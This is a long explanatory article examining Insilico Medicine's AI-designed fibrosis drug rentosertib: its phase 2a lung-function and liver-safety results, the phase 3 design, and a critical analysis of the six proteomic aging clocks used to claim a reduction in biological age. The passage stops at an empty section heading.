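# Rentosertib's biological-age result and the path to approved drugs that treat aging

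## Rentosertib, pulmonary fibrosis and clocks that estimate biological age

Rentosertib is an experimental drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a progressive scarring of the lungs that has no known cause and mostly affects older adults. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used artificial intelligence both to choose the drug's target protein and to design the molecule. In September 2026, Insilico's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, and company and academic co-authors reported in *Integration of proteomic aging clocks in a phase 2a clinical trial* that six proteomic aging clocks gave younger readings for patients who took the drug. These clocks are statistical models that estimate age, or risk of death, from the levels of many proteins in the blood. The blood samples came from 42 of the 71 patients in a 12-week lung trial, according to The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug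 lowered biological age markers*.

If rentosertib slowed aging, people with healthy lungs might want it too, and Insilico would need a regulator to approve it for something other than fibrosis. No regulator recognizes aging as a condition that a drug can treat, and none accepts an aging clock as proof that a drug works, so it is unclear what a company would have to show to get a drug approved for aging. Zhavoronkov and his co-authors also concede that they cannot tell from their data whether the drug slowed aging or only treated the lungs.

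### The disease and its drugs

In IPF, the tissue around the lungs' air sacs thickens and stiffens, and breathing gets harder as the scarring spreads. The FDA, the US drug regulator, says patients are usually diagnosed between the ages of 60 and 70. Some decline slowly and others fast, and many have acute exacerbations, in which symptoms suddenly worsen. *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a notice from PUMCH, the Beijing hospital that led the rentosertib trial, puts the number of patients worldwide at about 5 million and mean survival at three to four years after diagnosis. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) gives a median survival of two to three years for untreated patients.

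Doctors track the disease through forced vital capacity (FVC), the volume of air a person can force out after a full breath. *The hallmarks of aging*, an Insilico perspective article on IPF as a model of aging, puts the normal loss of FVC in older adults at 13 to 34 mL a year and the loss in untreated IPF at 130 to 210 mL a year. Even the lowest figure for untreated IPF is nearly four times the highest figure for normal aging.

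Pirfenidone and nintedanib have been the standard treatments since the FDA approved them in 2014. Both interfere with the signals that make fibroblasts, the cells that produce connective tissue, turn into myofibroblasts and lay down scar. Pirfenidone suppresses TGF-β, the main such signal, while nintedanib, originally a cancer drug, blocks the receptors for three growth factors. Neither drug stops or reverses the scarring, and only a lung transplant extends life by much. In October 2025 the FDA approved nerandomilast, a tablet that inhibits the enzyme PDE4B and slows the loss of lung function (Pulmonary Fibrosis Foundation, *FDA approves Nerandomilast (Jascayd) for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, 2025). Inhaled treprostinil may follow, and McCrear (2026), in *FDA Accepts Inhaled Treprostinil sNDA for IPF*, expects the agency to finish its review in late April 2027. Rentosertib would therefore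 join several other treatments, but no existing drug repairs the lungs.

### From a ranked list to a molecule

Rentosertib inhibits TNIK, a protein kinase (an enzyme that switches other proteins on or off by attaching phosphate groups to them). TNIK acts in several signaling pathways. *Most Promising Emerging Therapies for Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a 2026 review, describes it as an essential activator of Wnt signaling, which helps control how cells grow and specialize. The review also links TNIK to the TGF-β pathway.

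Insilico found this target with PandaOmics, its software for ranking genes as possible drug targets. Ren and colleagues used the software to combine molecular data from the tissue of IPF patients with maps of how proteins interact and text from publications, grant applications and clinical trials. To check the method, they had trained its models on data from before a cut-off date and tested whether the predictions matched targets that drug companies later took up. For fibrosis, they narrowed the search to kinases that a small molecule could plausibly block and that few people had studied in this disease. TNIK ranked first among the five leading candidates.

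That ranking covered only little-studied kinases, because the filters had already removed everything else, so it did not identify the best target for IPF overall. The link to fibrosis also had some earlier support. Other researchers had reported that a TNIK inhibitor dampened TGF-β's effects in a lung cancer cell line, but nobody had pursued TNIK as a treatment for IPF.

Aging's role in the choice is less clear than Insilico's later descriptions suggest. Biologists often describe aging through its "hallmarks", processes such as accumulating DNA damage, stem cell exhaustion and chronic inflammation. *The hallmarks of aging* links rentosertib to six of them: nutrient sensing, stiffening of the matrix around cells, genomic instability, stem cell exhaustion, altered communication between cells, and cellular senescence. Zhavoronkov, answering the reviewers of the clock paper, called rentosertib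 a drug "rationally designed to target aging hallmarks".

The earlier papers support a weaker claim, that Insilico picked TNIK for fibrosis and had reason to think it mattered in aging too. That is a respectable basis for a drug but a weaker one for calling it an aging drug by design. Ren and colleagues ranked TNIK on fibrosis data and cited a separate analysis linking it to aging as corroboration. In that analysis, *Hallmarks of aging-based dual-purpose disease and age-associated targets* (2022), Pun, Leung and colleagues ran PandaOmics on 14 diseases of aging, including IPF, then searched the literature for links between the top 300 genes and the hallmarks of aging, which they found for 145 genes. They list TNIK among the 30 related to matrix stiffness, but not among the nine targets they finally recommended. They also mention that PandaOmics had already nominated targets for IPF.

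Insilico designed the molecule with Chemistry42, its software for generating chemical structures. Crystal structures of TNIK were already public, so Ren and colleagues could target the pocket where the kinase binds ATP, its source of phosphate. Thirty generative models generated compounds in parallel and shared scores, and chemists made and tested the most promising compounds. The early ones bound TNIK tightly, but, as is common in drug development, liver enzymes broke them down too fast and they dissolved poorly. Further rounds of design produced INS018_055, later renamed rentosertib, which halves TNIK's activity at a concentration of 31 nanomolar. In a screen of 430 kinases, it inhibited TNIK the most, though at higher concentrations it also blocks several others, including a receptor for TGF-β.

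The work took about 18 months from target discovery to a preclinical candidate, the compound a company selects for the formal safety studies that come before human trials. In Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico's scientists say the company averages 13 months from the start of a project to a candidate, compared with 2.5 to 4 years for the industry. These are the company's own figures, and they cover the stage before anyone knows whether a drug works.

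### Evidence from cells and animals

Ren and colleagues began with lung fibroblasts from three IPF patients and three healthy donors. They added TGF-β to push the cells toward making scar tissue. Rentosertib blocked this change, and did so at somewhat lower concentrations in the patients' cells.

They then scarred the lungs of mice with bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug, and treated the animals for two weeks. The lowest dose of rentosertib cut the scarred area by more than half and the two higher doses by more than three quarters, roughly matching nintedanib. Mice given both rentosertib and pirfenidone did best. Rats that inhaled the drug recovered some of their FVC at every dose. The drug also reduced scarring in the kidneys of mice and, as a topical treatment, in the skin of rats. In a first safety trial with 78 healthy volunteers, side effects were mostly mild.

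These results were consistent across three organs and made a reasonable case for testing the drug in patients. But the animals had sudden injuries, not a disease that builds up over years, and Ren and colleagues note that earlier IPF targets have failed to become effective therapies. None of the experiments measured aging or lifespan.

The more direct evidence on aging comes from cell cultures. Senescent cells have permanently stopped dividing and release inflammatory substances that can damage surrounding tissue. They accumulate with age, and researchers suspect they help drive IPF. Senolytic drugs kill these cells, while senomorphic drugs leave them alive and suppress what they release.

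Tang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Driven Robotics Laboratory Identifies Pharmacological TNIK Inhibition as a Potent Senomorphic Agent*, tested rentosertib on human fibroblasts in Insilico's automated laboratory. They made many lung cells senescent by exposing them to the chemotherapy drug doxorubicin for two hours, then gave them rentosertib for three days. Fewer cells took up a stain that marks senescence, while the total number of cells held steady, so the drug had not simply killed the senescent ones. The cells also made less of several inflammatory signals. Silencing the TNIK gene had a similar effect on staining. That control matters because the team used up to 10 micromolar of rentosertib, hundreds of times the concentration that halves TNIK's activity, and at such levels the drug probably also inhibits other kinases.

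In a longer experiment, the researchers let lung fibroblasts divide for eight weeks, until the cells became senescent. Rentosertib again lowered the number of stained cells and their inflammatory secretions. But it did not extend how long the cells could divide, and it did not change the activity of *p16* and *p21*, two genes that keep senescent cells from dividing. The drug most likely makes old cells less inflammatory without making them young. That could still help considerably in a body where their secretions do harm, but some of the comparisons used only three samples per group, and fibroblasts in a dish, without an immune system or bloodstream, can't show how much the effect would matter in a person.

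### How a protein clock estimates age

Researchers build clocks to estimate biological age because nobody can measure aging directly. Xiao, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Proteomic aging clocks in epidemiological studies*, favor clocks based on proteins because drugs act on proteins and doctors already use some of them to judge a patient's prognosis.

Building a clock starts with a large group of people. For *Organ-specific proteomic aging clocks predict disease and longevity across diverse populations* (2025), researchers used blood from 43,616 participants in UK Biobank, a long-running British health study, and then checked their clocks on 3,977 people in China and 800 in the United States. The computer receives each person's protein levels and actual age and looks for the formula that best predicts the one from the other. In the simplest clocks the formula is a weighted sum:

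predicted age = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Each x is the level of one protein, each b is that protein's fitted weight, and b₀ is a constant. Proteins that rise with age tend to get positive weights, and those that fall tend to get negative ones. With thousands of proteins, a formula can easily fit chance patterns in the sample, so researchers usually add a penalty that shrinks the weights of unhelpful proteins toward zero, then test the clock on people whose data weren't used to fit it. Some clocks replace the sum with a more flexible model, but the output is still a number of years.

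Researchers use the clock to measure the gap between a person's predicted and actual age. If a 65-year-old's blood gives a predicted age of 71, the gap is plus six years. A positive gap is usually called "age acceleration". People with larger gaps get more age-related disease and die sooner on average. But Fight Aging!'s *Age Acceleration in Various Proteomic Clocks Correlates with Risk of Mortality*, a commentary on one large comparison, points out that the clocks are not much better predictors than lifestyle indicators. In a trial, the relevant measure is the change in the gap. Twelve weeks add less than a quarter of a year to anyone's actual age, so a drop of several years in predicted age comes almost entirely from changes in the proteins.

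The biological age a clock gives depends heavily on what its builders designed it to predict. A chronological clock predicts years since birth. A perfect one would return everyone's actual age and reveal nothing else, so any useful information about health has to come from its errors. Mortality clocks avoid this problem by predicting death. Their builders follow a group for years, record who dies, and weight the proteins by how well they predict death. They can then express a person's risk as the age at which an average member of the group has the same risk.

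The two kinds of clock can disagree sharply about a sick person. Someone with a fatal lung disease may be 65 but face the risk of death of someone much older. When a reviewer objected that some of the clocks tracked the IPF patients' actual ages poorly, Zhavoronkov replied that mortality clocks should read high for patients with a median survival of three to four years. This complicates a drug trial, because a treatment that improves the lung could lower a mortality clock's reading whether or not it affects aging elsewhere in the body.

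### From a biomarker to an approval

A clock reading is a biomarker, a measurable sign of a biological state or of a response to treatment. Blood pressure and FVC are also biomarkers. A clinical endpoint measures how patients feel, how they function or how long they survive. Clinical endpoints can take years to collect, so regulators sometimes accept a surrogate endpoint instead, a measurement that good evidence ties to the clinical outcome. Very few biomarkers qualify. FVC is used as a surrogate endpoint in IPF. The FDA approved nerandomilast based on two placebo-controlled trials whose primary endpoint was the change in FVC.

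Regulators also approve a drug for a particular indication, the condition and patient group for which a company may market it. Nerandomilast's first indication was IPF. A company developing a geroprotector, a drug that slows aging itself, has no obvious indication to apply for.

The case for a drug that treats aging rests on the geroscience hypothesis. Age is the main risk factor for most common chronic diseases, including heart disease, dementia, diabetes and fibrosis. If the same underlying processes drive many of these diseases, slowing those processes should delay many of them at once, whereas a conventional drug delays one and leaves the patient exposed to the rest. Pun and colleagues describe the goal as extending the healthy years of life as well as its length. They count hundreds of compounds that lengthen life in laboratory organisms and call the step to humans a major challenge.

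*The hallmarks of aging* proposes IPF as a way to take that step. The article scores 13 diseases by how strongly their known drug targets cluster in pathways related to the hallmarks, and IPF ranks among the top four, with type 2 diabetes, Parkinson's disease and rheumatoid arthritis. IPF also progresses fast and has well-defined endpoints, so a trial can produce results quickly. The article concludes that a potential geroprotector should first be shown to work against a disease of aging.

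This is a sensible minimum requirement, but it cannot identify drugs that slow aging, because pirfenidone and nintedanib meet it too. The scores also depend on which targets researchers have chosen to study. Tang and colleagues give a more practical reason for starting with a disease, which is that a longevity drug often has to treat something specific before its development can pay for itself. Rentosertib took that route, so the first human evidence about its effect on aging comes from seriously ill people in a placebo-controlled trial. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran the trial, reported in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, to find out whether the drug was safe and helped patients breathe.

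## The placebo-controlled trial in lung patients

Phase 2a trials are small studies that often give a drug to patients for the first time, mainly to see whether they tolerate it. Rentosertib's phase 2a trial ran in China from June 2023 to August 2024 and enrolled 71 people with IPF. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups of 18 took rentosertib for 12 weeks, at 30 mg once daily, 30 mg twice daily or 60 mg once daily, and a group of 17 took a placebo. Neither the patients nor the investigators knew who was getting the drug.

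According to Syfrah's *NCT05938920* (2023), a copy of the trial's registry record, patients had to be at least 40 years old, with an FVC of at least 40% of the value predicted for a healthy person. The trial excluded people who had had an acute exacerbation in the previous four months or were unwilling to give up smoking. These rules kept out the least stable patients, whose lungs might have changed sharply within 12 weeks regardless of treatment. The record lists 22 hospitals, while The Next Web counts 21.

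Patients already on pirfenidone or nintedanib could keep taking it if their treatment had been stable for more than eight weeks. Doctors would probably add rentosertib to these existing drugs at first. But allowing these drugs in the trial makes the results harder to interpret, because groups of 18 can easily differ by chance in how many people take each one.

### Lung function after 12 weeks

Safety was the trial's primary endpoint, and forced vital capacity (FVC) was a secondary one. The trial was too small to settle whether the drug helps people breathe. FVC rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients taking 60 mg once daily, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true averages that fit the data) of 10.9 to 185.9 mL. It fell by an average of 20.3 mL in the placebo group, with an interval from a loss of 116.1 mL to a gain of 75.6 mL. The gain attracted attention because existing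 drugs only slow the decline in FVC.

When Insilico Medicine (2026) announced its phase 3 trial, it described the lung results as dose-dependent, which slightly overstates the pattern. Two of the regimens delivered the same 60 mg a day, but patients who took 30 mg twice daily gained less than those who took 60 mg once daily. Higher peaks of the drug in the blood might explain the difference, or it might be due to chance.

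The comparison with placebo is also less certain than the two averages suggest. The groups differ by 118.7 mL. Each average has its own margin of error, 87.5 mL for the drug and about 95.9 mL for placebo, and the margin for the difference combines them:

√(87.5² + 95.9²) ≈ 130 mL

By a rough calculation, the true difference could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 250 mL. The trial therefore did not clearly show that its best regimen worked better than placebo.

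Even the middle of that range, 119 mL, would be remarkable. AJMC's *Nerandomilast Slows Lung Function Decline in Patients With IPF* (2025) reports a phase 3 trial of 1,177 patients in which the higher dose of nerandomilast reduced FVC loss by 68.8 mL compared with placebo over 52 weeks. Rentosertib would have to achieve nearly twice that in less than a quarter of the time. Small trials that test several regimens tend to exaggerate the effect of the best one, because the group with the best result has usually also been lucky. The true effect is probably a good deal smaller than 119 mL.

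### One patient in the placebo group

Insilico has also given a different figure for the placebo group, a loss of 62.3 mL. The company got this figure by removing one outlier. If both figures are simple averages and all 17 patients counted toward the first, it is easy to work out what happened to that person. The total change for 17 patients, minus the total for the remaining 16, leaves the outlier:

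17 × (−20.3) − 16 × (−62.3) ≈ +652 mL

One person on placebo apparently gained about 650 mL of lung capacity in 12 weeks. Scarred lungs are very unlikely to improve that much that quickly. FVC depends on how hard a person blows, so a poor effort at the first visit would make a normal effort at the last look like a recovery. A chest infection that cleared up between the visits could have a similar effect.

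Leaving such a reading out is defensible, but doing so moves the placebo average by 42 mL in rentosertib's favor, which is more than half of nerandomilast's whole benefit. Statisticians prefer to set rules for outliers before anyone sees the results, partly because people look harder for errors in results they don't like. A false gain in the 60 mg once-daily group would have looked like a success. If one of its 18 patients had a reading like the outlier's, the average gain among the other 17 would be about 66 mL, rather than the group's 98 mL.

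The outlier, a patient in the placebo group, also accounts for most of that group's spread. Without this patient, the margin of error shrinks and the whole interval for the difference between the groups lies above zero, so the statistical case for the drug depends on whether the patient is included.

Other IPF data suggest that neither placebo figure is unusual. In a 257-patient trial of deupirfenidone, a modified form of pirfenidone, the placebo group lost an estimated 110.7 mL over 26 weeks (HCPLive, 2026), or about 51 mL per 12 weeks at a steady pace. The usual loss in untreated IPF works out to 30 to 48 mL over 12 weeks. Some patients in the rentosertib trial were on other antifibrotic drugs and should have declined more slowly. An ordinary placebo group would probably have had a result between Insilico's two figures, so the drug looks promising, but the size of its effect is unknown.

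### Side effects and the liver

Thirteen of the 18 patients on 30 mg once daily had at least one adverse event, as did 15 of 18 on each of the other two regimens and 12 of 17 on placebo. Serious events related to treatment were uncommon and occurred at similar rates across the groups. Xu and colleagues concluded that the drug was safe and well tolerated.

The primary endpoint is crude, though. It counts everyone who had any new or worsening health problem between the first dose and 17 days after the last, so a cold counts as much as a liver injury. Such problems were also common without the drug, affecting 71% of the placebo group. With 17 people on placebo, the trial could easily have missed a real increase of 20 percentage points.

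Liver toxicity and diarrhea were the most common reasons people stopped treatment. The Next Web reported that seven patients stopped because of liver toxicity, and that four of them were also taking nintedanib. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, a 2026 survey of experimental IPF drugs, classes liver toxicity, diarrhea and low potassium as rare events in this trial. That seems to understate the liver toxicity, because seven of 71 patients is about one in ten, within three months.

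Nintedanib may have contributed to some of these cases. It can raise liver enzymes and often causes diarrhea by itself, and taking two drugs that both strain the liver could be worse than taking either alone. Nintedanib can't explain the other three cases, but pirfenidone can also harm the liver and may have contributed to some of them. Seven cases are too few to determine each drug's role. If patients cannot safely combine rentosertib with nintedanib, doctors will have to choose between a new drug and one with a decade of evidence behind it.

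Insilico is also developing an inhaled version of rentosertib, which China's drug regulator has cleared for human trials. The company expects it to work at lower doses and to expose the rest of the body to less of the drug, which should reduce side effects. That could make it a good treatment for IPF, but it would be an odd one for aging, since a drug meant to slow aging throughout the body has to reach more than the lungs.

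### A higher bar for healthy people

Most people with IPF would probably accept the liver risk if the drug worked. The disease usually kills within a few years, and regular blood tests can often catch liver trouble early enough to stop the drug. But a healthy 65-year-old may have 20 good years ahead and no symptoms to relieve, and would have to take a geroprotector for years to get much out of it. A drug that made one in ten healthy users stop for liver toxicity within 12 weeks would have little chance of approval for them.

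Rarer harms are a bigger problem, because small trials cannot detect them. If none of the 54 patients on rentosertib had suffered a particular injury, its true risk could still be about 5%. This estimate comes from the rule of three, which says that when none of *n* people has an event, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its risk is about 3/*n*. To rule out a risk of one in 1,000, a company would need to treat about 3,000 people without a case. A one-in-1,000 risk might be tolerable in a fatal disease, but among a million healthy users it would mean about 1,000 injured people.

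The existing evidence in healthy people falls far short of this. It consists of the 78-person phase 1 trial and a separate one in China, which Ren and colleagues say gave comparable safety results. Phase 1 trials are short and mostly detect problems that appear quickly, so they can't show what years of blocking TNIK would do. Because the kinase acts in several signaling pathways, long-term effects outside the lung are a real possibility.

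The phase 2a results might overstate the danger for healthy users, who wouldn't have scarred lungs and mostly wouldn't be taking nintedanib. A lower dose might also be enough for them. And a drug that delayed heart disease, dementia and cancer could justify some risk. But regulators weigh harm against benefit, and nobody has yet measured any benefit of rentosertib in healthy people.

### The phase 3 trial

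Reports differ on when phase 3 began, mostly because some count from the trial's registration in July 2026 and others from the first dose, which Insilico reported in September. Insilico announced the trial's "initiation" on July 7, when it was already listed in the Chinese and US registries, and The Next Web dates phase 3 from that month. But the same announcement called the study "upcoming", as did the Chinese version published a day later, *英矽智能首款AI药物进入III期临床研究* (Insilico Medicine, 2026). On September 9, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had dosed the first patient in the trial, now named GENESIS-IPF-3.

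The trial (NCT07687459) will enroll 320 people with IPF at 47 centers in China and give them rentosertib or placebo once daily for 52 weeks. Its primary endpoint is the annual rate of decline in FVC. The key secondary endpoint is the time until a patient's disease first progresses, and the investigators will also track quality of life and how well the lungs transfer gas into the blood.

This design should fix several weaknesses of phase 2a. A year is long enough to tell a lasting slowdown from a one-time gain that later fades. Researchers usually estimate an annual rate from repeated measurements, so one poor breathing test matters less. The larger groups also help. If Insilico splits the patients evenly and they vary as much as they did in phase 2a, the margin of error on the difference between groups would fall from about 130 mL to about 43 mL. It will probably be wider, since differences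 in patients' lung function grow over a year. A patient like the outlier would move the average of a 160-person group by only about 4 mL.

Less evidence supports the choice of regimen. Drug companies often run a phase 2b trial to find the best dose before phase 3. Insilico skipped that step in China while preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong, according to Scrip's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. The July announcement specifies once-daily treatment but not the dose in milligrams. If Insilico chose 60 mg, it relied largely on results from 18 people. The once-daily schedule also excludes 30 mg twice daily, the regimen that changed the clock readings most in the 42-person blood substudy. Patients will also take tablets instead of the capsules used in phase 2a, so Insilico has to be sure that both deliver the same amount of drug to the blood.

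Insilico's July announcement gave no completion date, but phase 2a allows a rough estimate. That trial took about ten and a half months to recruit 71 people at 22 hospitals. At the same pace per hospital, 47 centers would take almost two years to recruit 320 people, and the last of them would finish treatment around mid-2029. Recruitment could well go faster, given the drug's publicity, but even then the 52-week treatment period rules out full results before late 2027.

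Some evidence from outside China should arrive sooner. Insilico has a second phase 2a trial in the United States, with a planned 60 patients and the same 12-week treatment period. FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT05975983*, a page that monitors whether sponsors report on time, lists the trial's completion date as February 2026 and the legal deadline for results as February 2027. The sponsor had posted no results as of the site's last check in March 2026. With 60 patients, FVC will be about as hard to measure as in the Chinese trial, but the results could show whether the liver problems recur in a different population. Scrip reported that Insilico also plans a larger US trial combining phases 2b and 3.

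None of the endpoints in Insilico's two July announcements is an aging biomarker. If phase 3 succeeds, it will support an approval for IPF but add little evidence about whether rentosertib treats aging. The company acknowledged a similar gap in July, writing that its results on senescent cells "do not establish Rentosertib as an anti-aging therapy". It could still collect blood during the trial and analyze it with the aging clocks afterward. Samples from 320 people over a year would be far more informative than the ones it has now.

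## The analysis of stored blood with six aging clocks

Insilico's stored blood samples come from 42 of the 71 people in the phase 2a trial, whose average age was about 67. They gave blood before treatment and after 2, 4 and 12 weeks. Zhavoronkov and his co-authors measured 2,841 proteins in the samples and used six proteomic aging clocks to test whether predicted age changed differently in people taking rentosertib than in people taking placebo. *Nature Biotechnology* published the study on September 7, 2026, with a *Peer Review File* containing the reviewers' objections and Zhavoronkov's replies.

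The investigators planned the blood draws in advance, but they can't have planned to use these clocks. The trial began in June 2023, and Zhavoronkov told the reviewers that all the clocks came out in 2024 or 2025 or were still awaiting publication. He accurately calls the analysis exploratory. Such an analysis can find a real effect, but researchers choose its methods after the data exist, so others need to repeat the result before anyone relies on it.

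### Who is in the analysis

The analysis included 42 people, 11 from each of three trial groups and nine from the fourth. That is tiny for a drug trial but ordinary for research on aging. Zhavoronkov pointed the reviewers to a review of 22 trials of rapamycin, a well-known candidate drug for slowing aging, in which the median trial had 38 participants and lasted 82 days. This is a fair defense of publishing the study, but estimates from groups this small are still imprecise.

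A rough calculation gives a sense of the problem. Suppose a clock's reading for one person typically drifts by three years (one standard deviation) between two blood draws, for reasons unrelated to treatment. The margin of error on the difference between two groups of 11 would then be:

1.96 × 3 × √(1/11 + 1/11) ≈ 2.5 years

Under that assumption, the study could barely detect a drug that truly lowered predicted age by three years, and it could not distinguish a one-year effect from no effect.

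The 42 people were also not a random sample of the trial's participants. Zhavoronkov first told the reviewers that the substudy included people who had completed the trial without a severe adverse event forcing them to stop. One reviewer objected that leaving out people who reacted badly could make the drug look better than it is. Zhavoronkov then called his description imprecise. According to the corrected version in the *Peer Review File*, participants had to complete the trial, provide their exact age and give written consent to the protein analysis.

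Even after the correction, the analysis leaves out anyone who quit the trial, probably including the seven patients who stopped because of liver toxicity. The liver makes many of the proteins in blood, so those patients may well have had unusual clock readings. Random assignment made the four groups comparable at the start of the trial, but the patients in each group who finished and consented may not have been comparable 12 weeks later.

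### What each clock predicts

ProtAge is a chronological clock, and the best tested of the six. *Proteomic aging clock predicts mortality and risk of common age-related diseases* reports that 204 of the 2,897 proteins measured in 45,441 UK Biobank participants were enough to predict age accurately. Predicted and actual age had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would be perfect. The clock did almost as well in 3,977 people in China, with a correlation of 0.92, which matters for rentosertib because its trial took place in China.

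OrganAge uses proteins associated with particular organs to estimate how those organs are aging. Its developers, who also worked with UK Biobank, made one version that predicts chronological age and another that predicts death. These count as two separate clocks in the rentosertib study.

PAC is a mortality clock. *Proteomic aging clock (PAC) predicts age‐related outcomes in middle‐aged and older adults* describes fitting it to data from 53,021 UK Biobank participants aged 39 to 70. Over an average follow-up of 13.3 years, 10.9% of them died, so the clock is based on about 5,800 deaths. Its readings have a correlation of 0.77 with actual age, a looser fit than ProtAge's, as expected for a mortality clock.

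PAOPAC is another clock for separate organs. Earlier organ clocks used gene activity to decide which organ a blood protein came from, which can assign proteins to the wrong organ. Xu, Chen and colleagues, in *Proteome-aware organ proxy aging clocks*, added data on which proteins the organs actually contain. In two outside datasets, they found that slower aging on PAOPAC accompanied improvements in people's physical condition. The other clocks have mostly been shown to predict who will get sick or die, but for a drug trial it matters more whether a clock changes when a person's health does.

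Insilico built the last clock, which the study calls ipfP3GPT. *AI-driven toolset for IPF and aging research associates lung fibrosis* (Galkin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the clock but uses that name for a different model, which generates profiles of gene activity. The clock is a neural network that predicts chronological age and was designed to emphasize four processes involved in fibrosis: TGF-β signaling, inflammation, oxidative stress and the remodeling of the matrix around cells. It was trained on 55,319 UK Biobank participants, and its average error on people left out of the fitting was 2.68 years.

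That accuracy is a little lower than ProtAge's, and Galkin and colleagues attribute this partly to the clock's emphasis on fibrosis. They had no suitable data from IPF patients, so they tested the clock on 84 people in a COVID-19 study, where severe cases measured 2.77 years older than healthy people. They also planned to validate it on rentosertib's phase 2 trial. The rentosertib study was therefore also a test of one of its six clocks, and the company that built that clock also makes the drug.

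### Six clocks, but not six independent groups

Supporters of the result emphasize how many clocks agreed. Michael Levitt, who won the 2013 Nobel Prize in chemistry, told The Next Web that the clocks came from "six independent groups" and "share neither their features nor their training data". Actu Alt Plus' *Rentosertib et âge biologique* (2026), an otherwise careful French fact-check, repeats the claim about features and training data.

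The count of groups is wrong. The six clocks come from five groups, because the same developers made both versions of OrganAge. One of the five is Insilico, so at most four are outside groups. Some of the clocks' developers, including Zhavoronkov, also co-wrote the rentosertib study. Having developers help apply their own clocks is good for getting the technical details right, but most readers wouldn't call it independence.

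The claim about training data is further off. ProtAge, PAC, ipfP3GPT and both versions of OrganAge all come from UK Biobank, so at least five of the six clocks share a source. They also share most of the same people, because the biobank had protein measurements for only a fraction of its half a million volunteers when researchers built these clocks. If the developers of ProtAge and PAC both drew on the pool of 55,319 people that Insilico used, simple arithmetic gives the smallest possible overlap:

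45,441 + 53,021 − 55,319 = 43,143

At least 43,143 people would then have contributed to both clocks, about 95% of the group used to develop ProtAge. If the pool was somewhat larger, this minimum would be lower, but the overlap would still be very large.

A reviewer noted in the *Peer Review File* that the clocks use many of the same proteins and that their developers trained them on similar outcomes. The trial and UK Biobank also both used Olink's measurement platform. If one of its tests gave a wrong reading for a protein that several clocks rely on, all of those clocks would shift together.

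Statisticians have a simple way to express how much a set of overlapping measurements is worth. If *k* clocks have an average correlation of *r* with one another, averaging them reduces random error only as much as averaging this many independent clocks would:

effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If the six clocks had an average correlation of 0.5, for example, they would provide about as much information as 1.7 independent clocks (6 / (1 + 5 × 0.5)). Zhavoronkov reported that most pairs of clocks were highly correlated, and that the correlation was weaker but still positive between chronological and mortality clocks.

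The agreement still makes it unlikely that the result comes from a quirk in one formula, which is a danger in studies that use a single clock. It also helps that both chronological and mortality clocks moved, since their developers fitted them to different outcomes. The team included every clock it could, even those that performed poorly in these patients. Zhavoronkov told the reviewers that showing only the most favorable clocks would have been dishonest, and he is right.

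But the clocks' agreement on direction is much less surprising than it sounds. The probability that all six would point toward a younger age by chance is somewhere between 1 in 64, if the clocks moved independently, and 1 in 2, if they always moved together.

### Lower readings, mostly at week 4

All six clocks gave lower predicted ages for patients on rentosertib. In the placebo group, predicted ages changed little, and on some clocks they rose. The difference was greatest at week 4, when five of the six clocks showed an effect in patients taking 30 mg twice daily.

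Accounts of what happened after week 4 differ slightly. *AI-Designed Drug Makes Patients' Blood Look Biologically Younger, Study Shows* (Öz, 2026) describes a plateau. The reviewers saw many clocks moving partway back toward their starting values by week 12, and Zhavoronkov accepted that description. Both can be true because the six clocks followed different courses. One reviewer asked about week 8, but the team had no samples between weeks 4 and 12, so the peak could have come later than week 4, and nobody knows when the readings began to level off or return.

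The study made 54 comparisons, one for each of the three regimens on each of the six clocks at each of the three later blood draws. The *Peer Review File* reports that 21 were statistically significant. Of the 18 comparisons for each regimen, nine were significant for 30 mg twice daily, seven for 60 mg once daily and five for 30 mg once daily.

These counts are weak evidence that one regimen works better than another. They record how often a result crossed a threshold, not the size of the effect, and the top two regimens differ by only two comparisons. Because the clocks overlap so much, a chance difference in one or two patients could easily produce that gap.

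Zhavoronkov suggested a pharmacological reason for the difference. A single 60 mg dose produces peak blood levels of the drug two to three times as high as either 30 mg regimen, and those peaks might affect other kinases or saturate the drug's targets. A reviewer replied that this was plausible but "entirely post-hoc", and that noise could explain the pattern equally well. Zhavoronkov called this a fair assessment. By then he had also agreed to describe the effect as depending on the regimen rather than the dose.

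The five significant results for 30 mg once daily are puzzling, because Zhavoronkov also told the reviewers that this regimen had a negligible effect on patients' proteins. Perhaps many shifts that were too small to detect individually added up to a detectable change in predicted age. The placebo group could also explain the results, because wherever the team compared treated patients with placebo, it used the same few placebo patients for all three regimens. If those patients' predicted ages happened to rise, every regimen would look better, including one that did nothing.

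### Changes in individual proteins

The team also analyzed each protein separately, using statistical models of how each person's levels changed over time. Levels of 326 proteins changed significantly in patients on rentosertib, compared with two in the placebo group. Actu Alt Plus converts these figures to 11.5% and 0.07% of the panel.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between the groups, because about three times as many people took the drug as took placebo, and changes are easier to detect in a larger group. But sample size alone is unlikely to explain why 326 proteins changed detectably with the drug and only two with placebo. The drug almost certainly changed the patients' blood, and this is the most solid finding in the study. It is also unremarkable, because any drug that helps treat a serious disease will probably alter many proteins.

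Zhavoronkov reported that only 5 to 9% of the protein changes were transient, meaning they were significant at an earlier blood draw but not at week 12. The rest persisted or appeared later. Even so, the clock readings leveled off or partly reversed, which he attributes to limits in how the clocks work.

These results all depend on one measurement platform. A reviewer asked the team to confirm the main changes with a standard laboratory test such as ELISA, which uses antibodies to measure one protein at a time. Zhavoronkov answered that the trial protocol did not allow further experiments on the patients' samples. The panel also doesn't measure TNIK, so the study offers only indirect signs that the drug acted on its target in these patients. The Next Web reports that Insilico deposited the protein data with the China National Center for Bioinformation and released its analysis software, so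 other researchers can check the calculations.

### Which patients became "three years younger"

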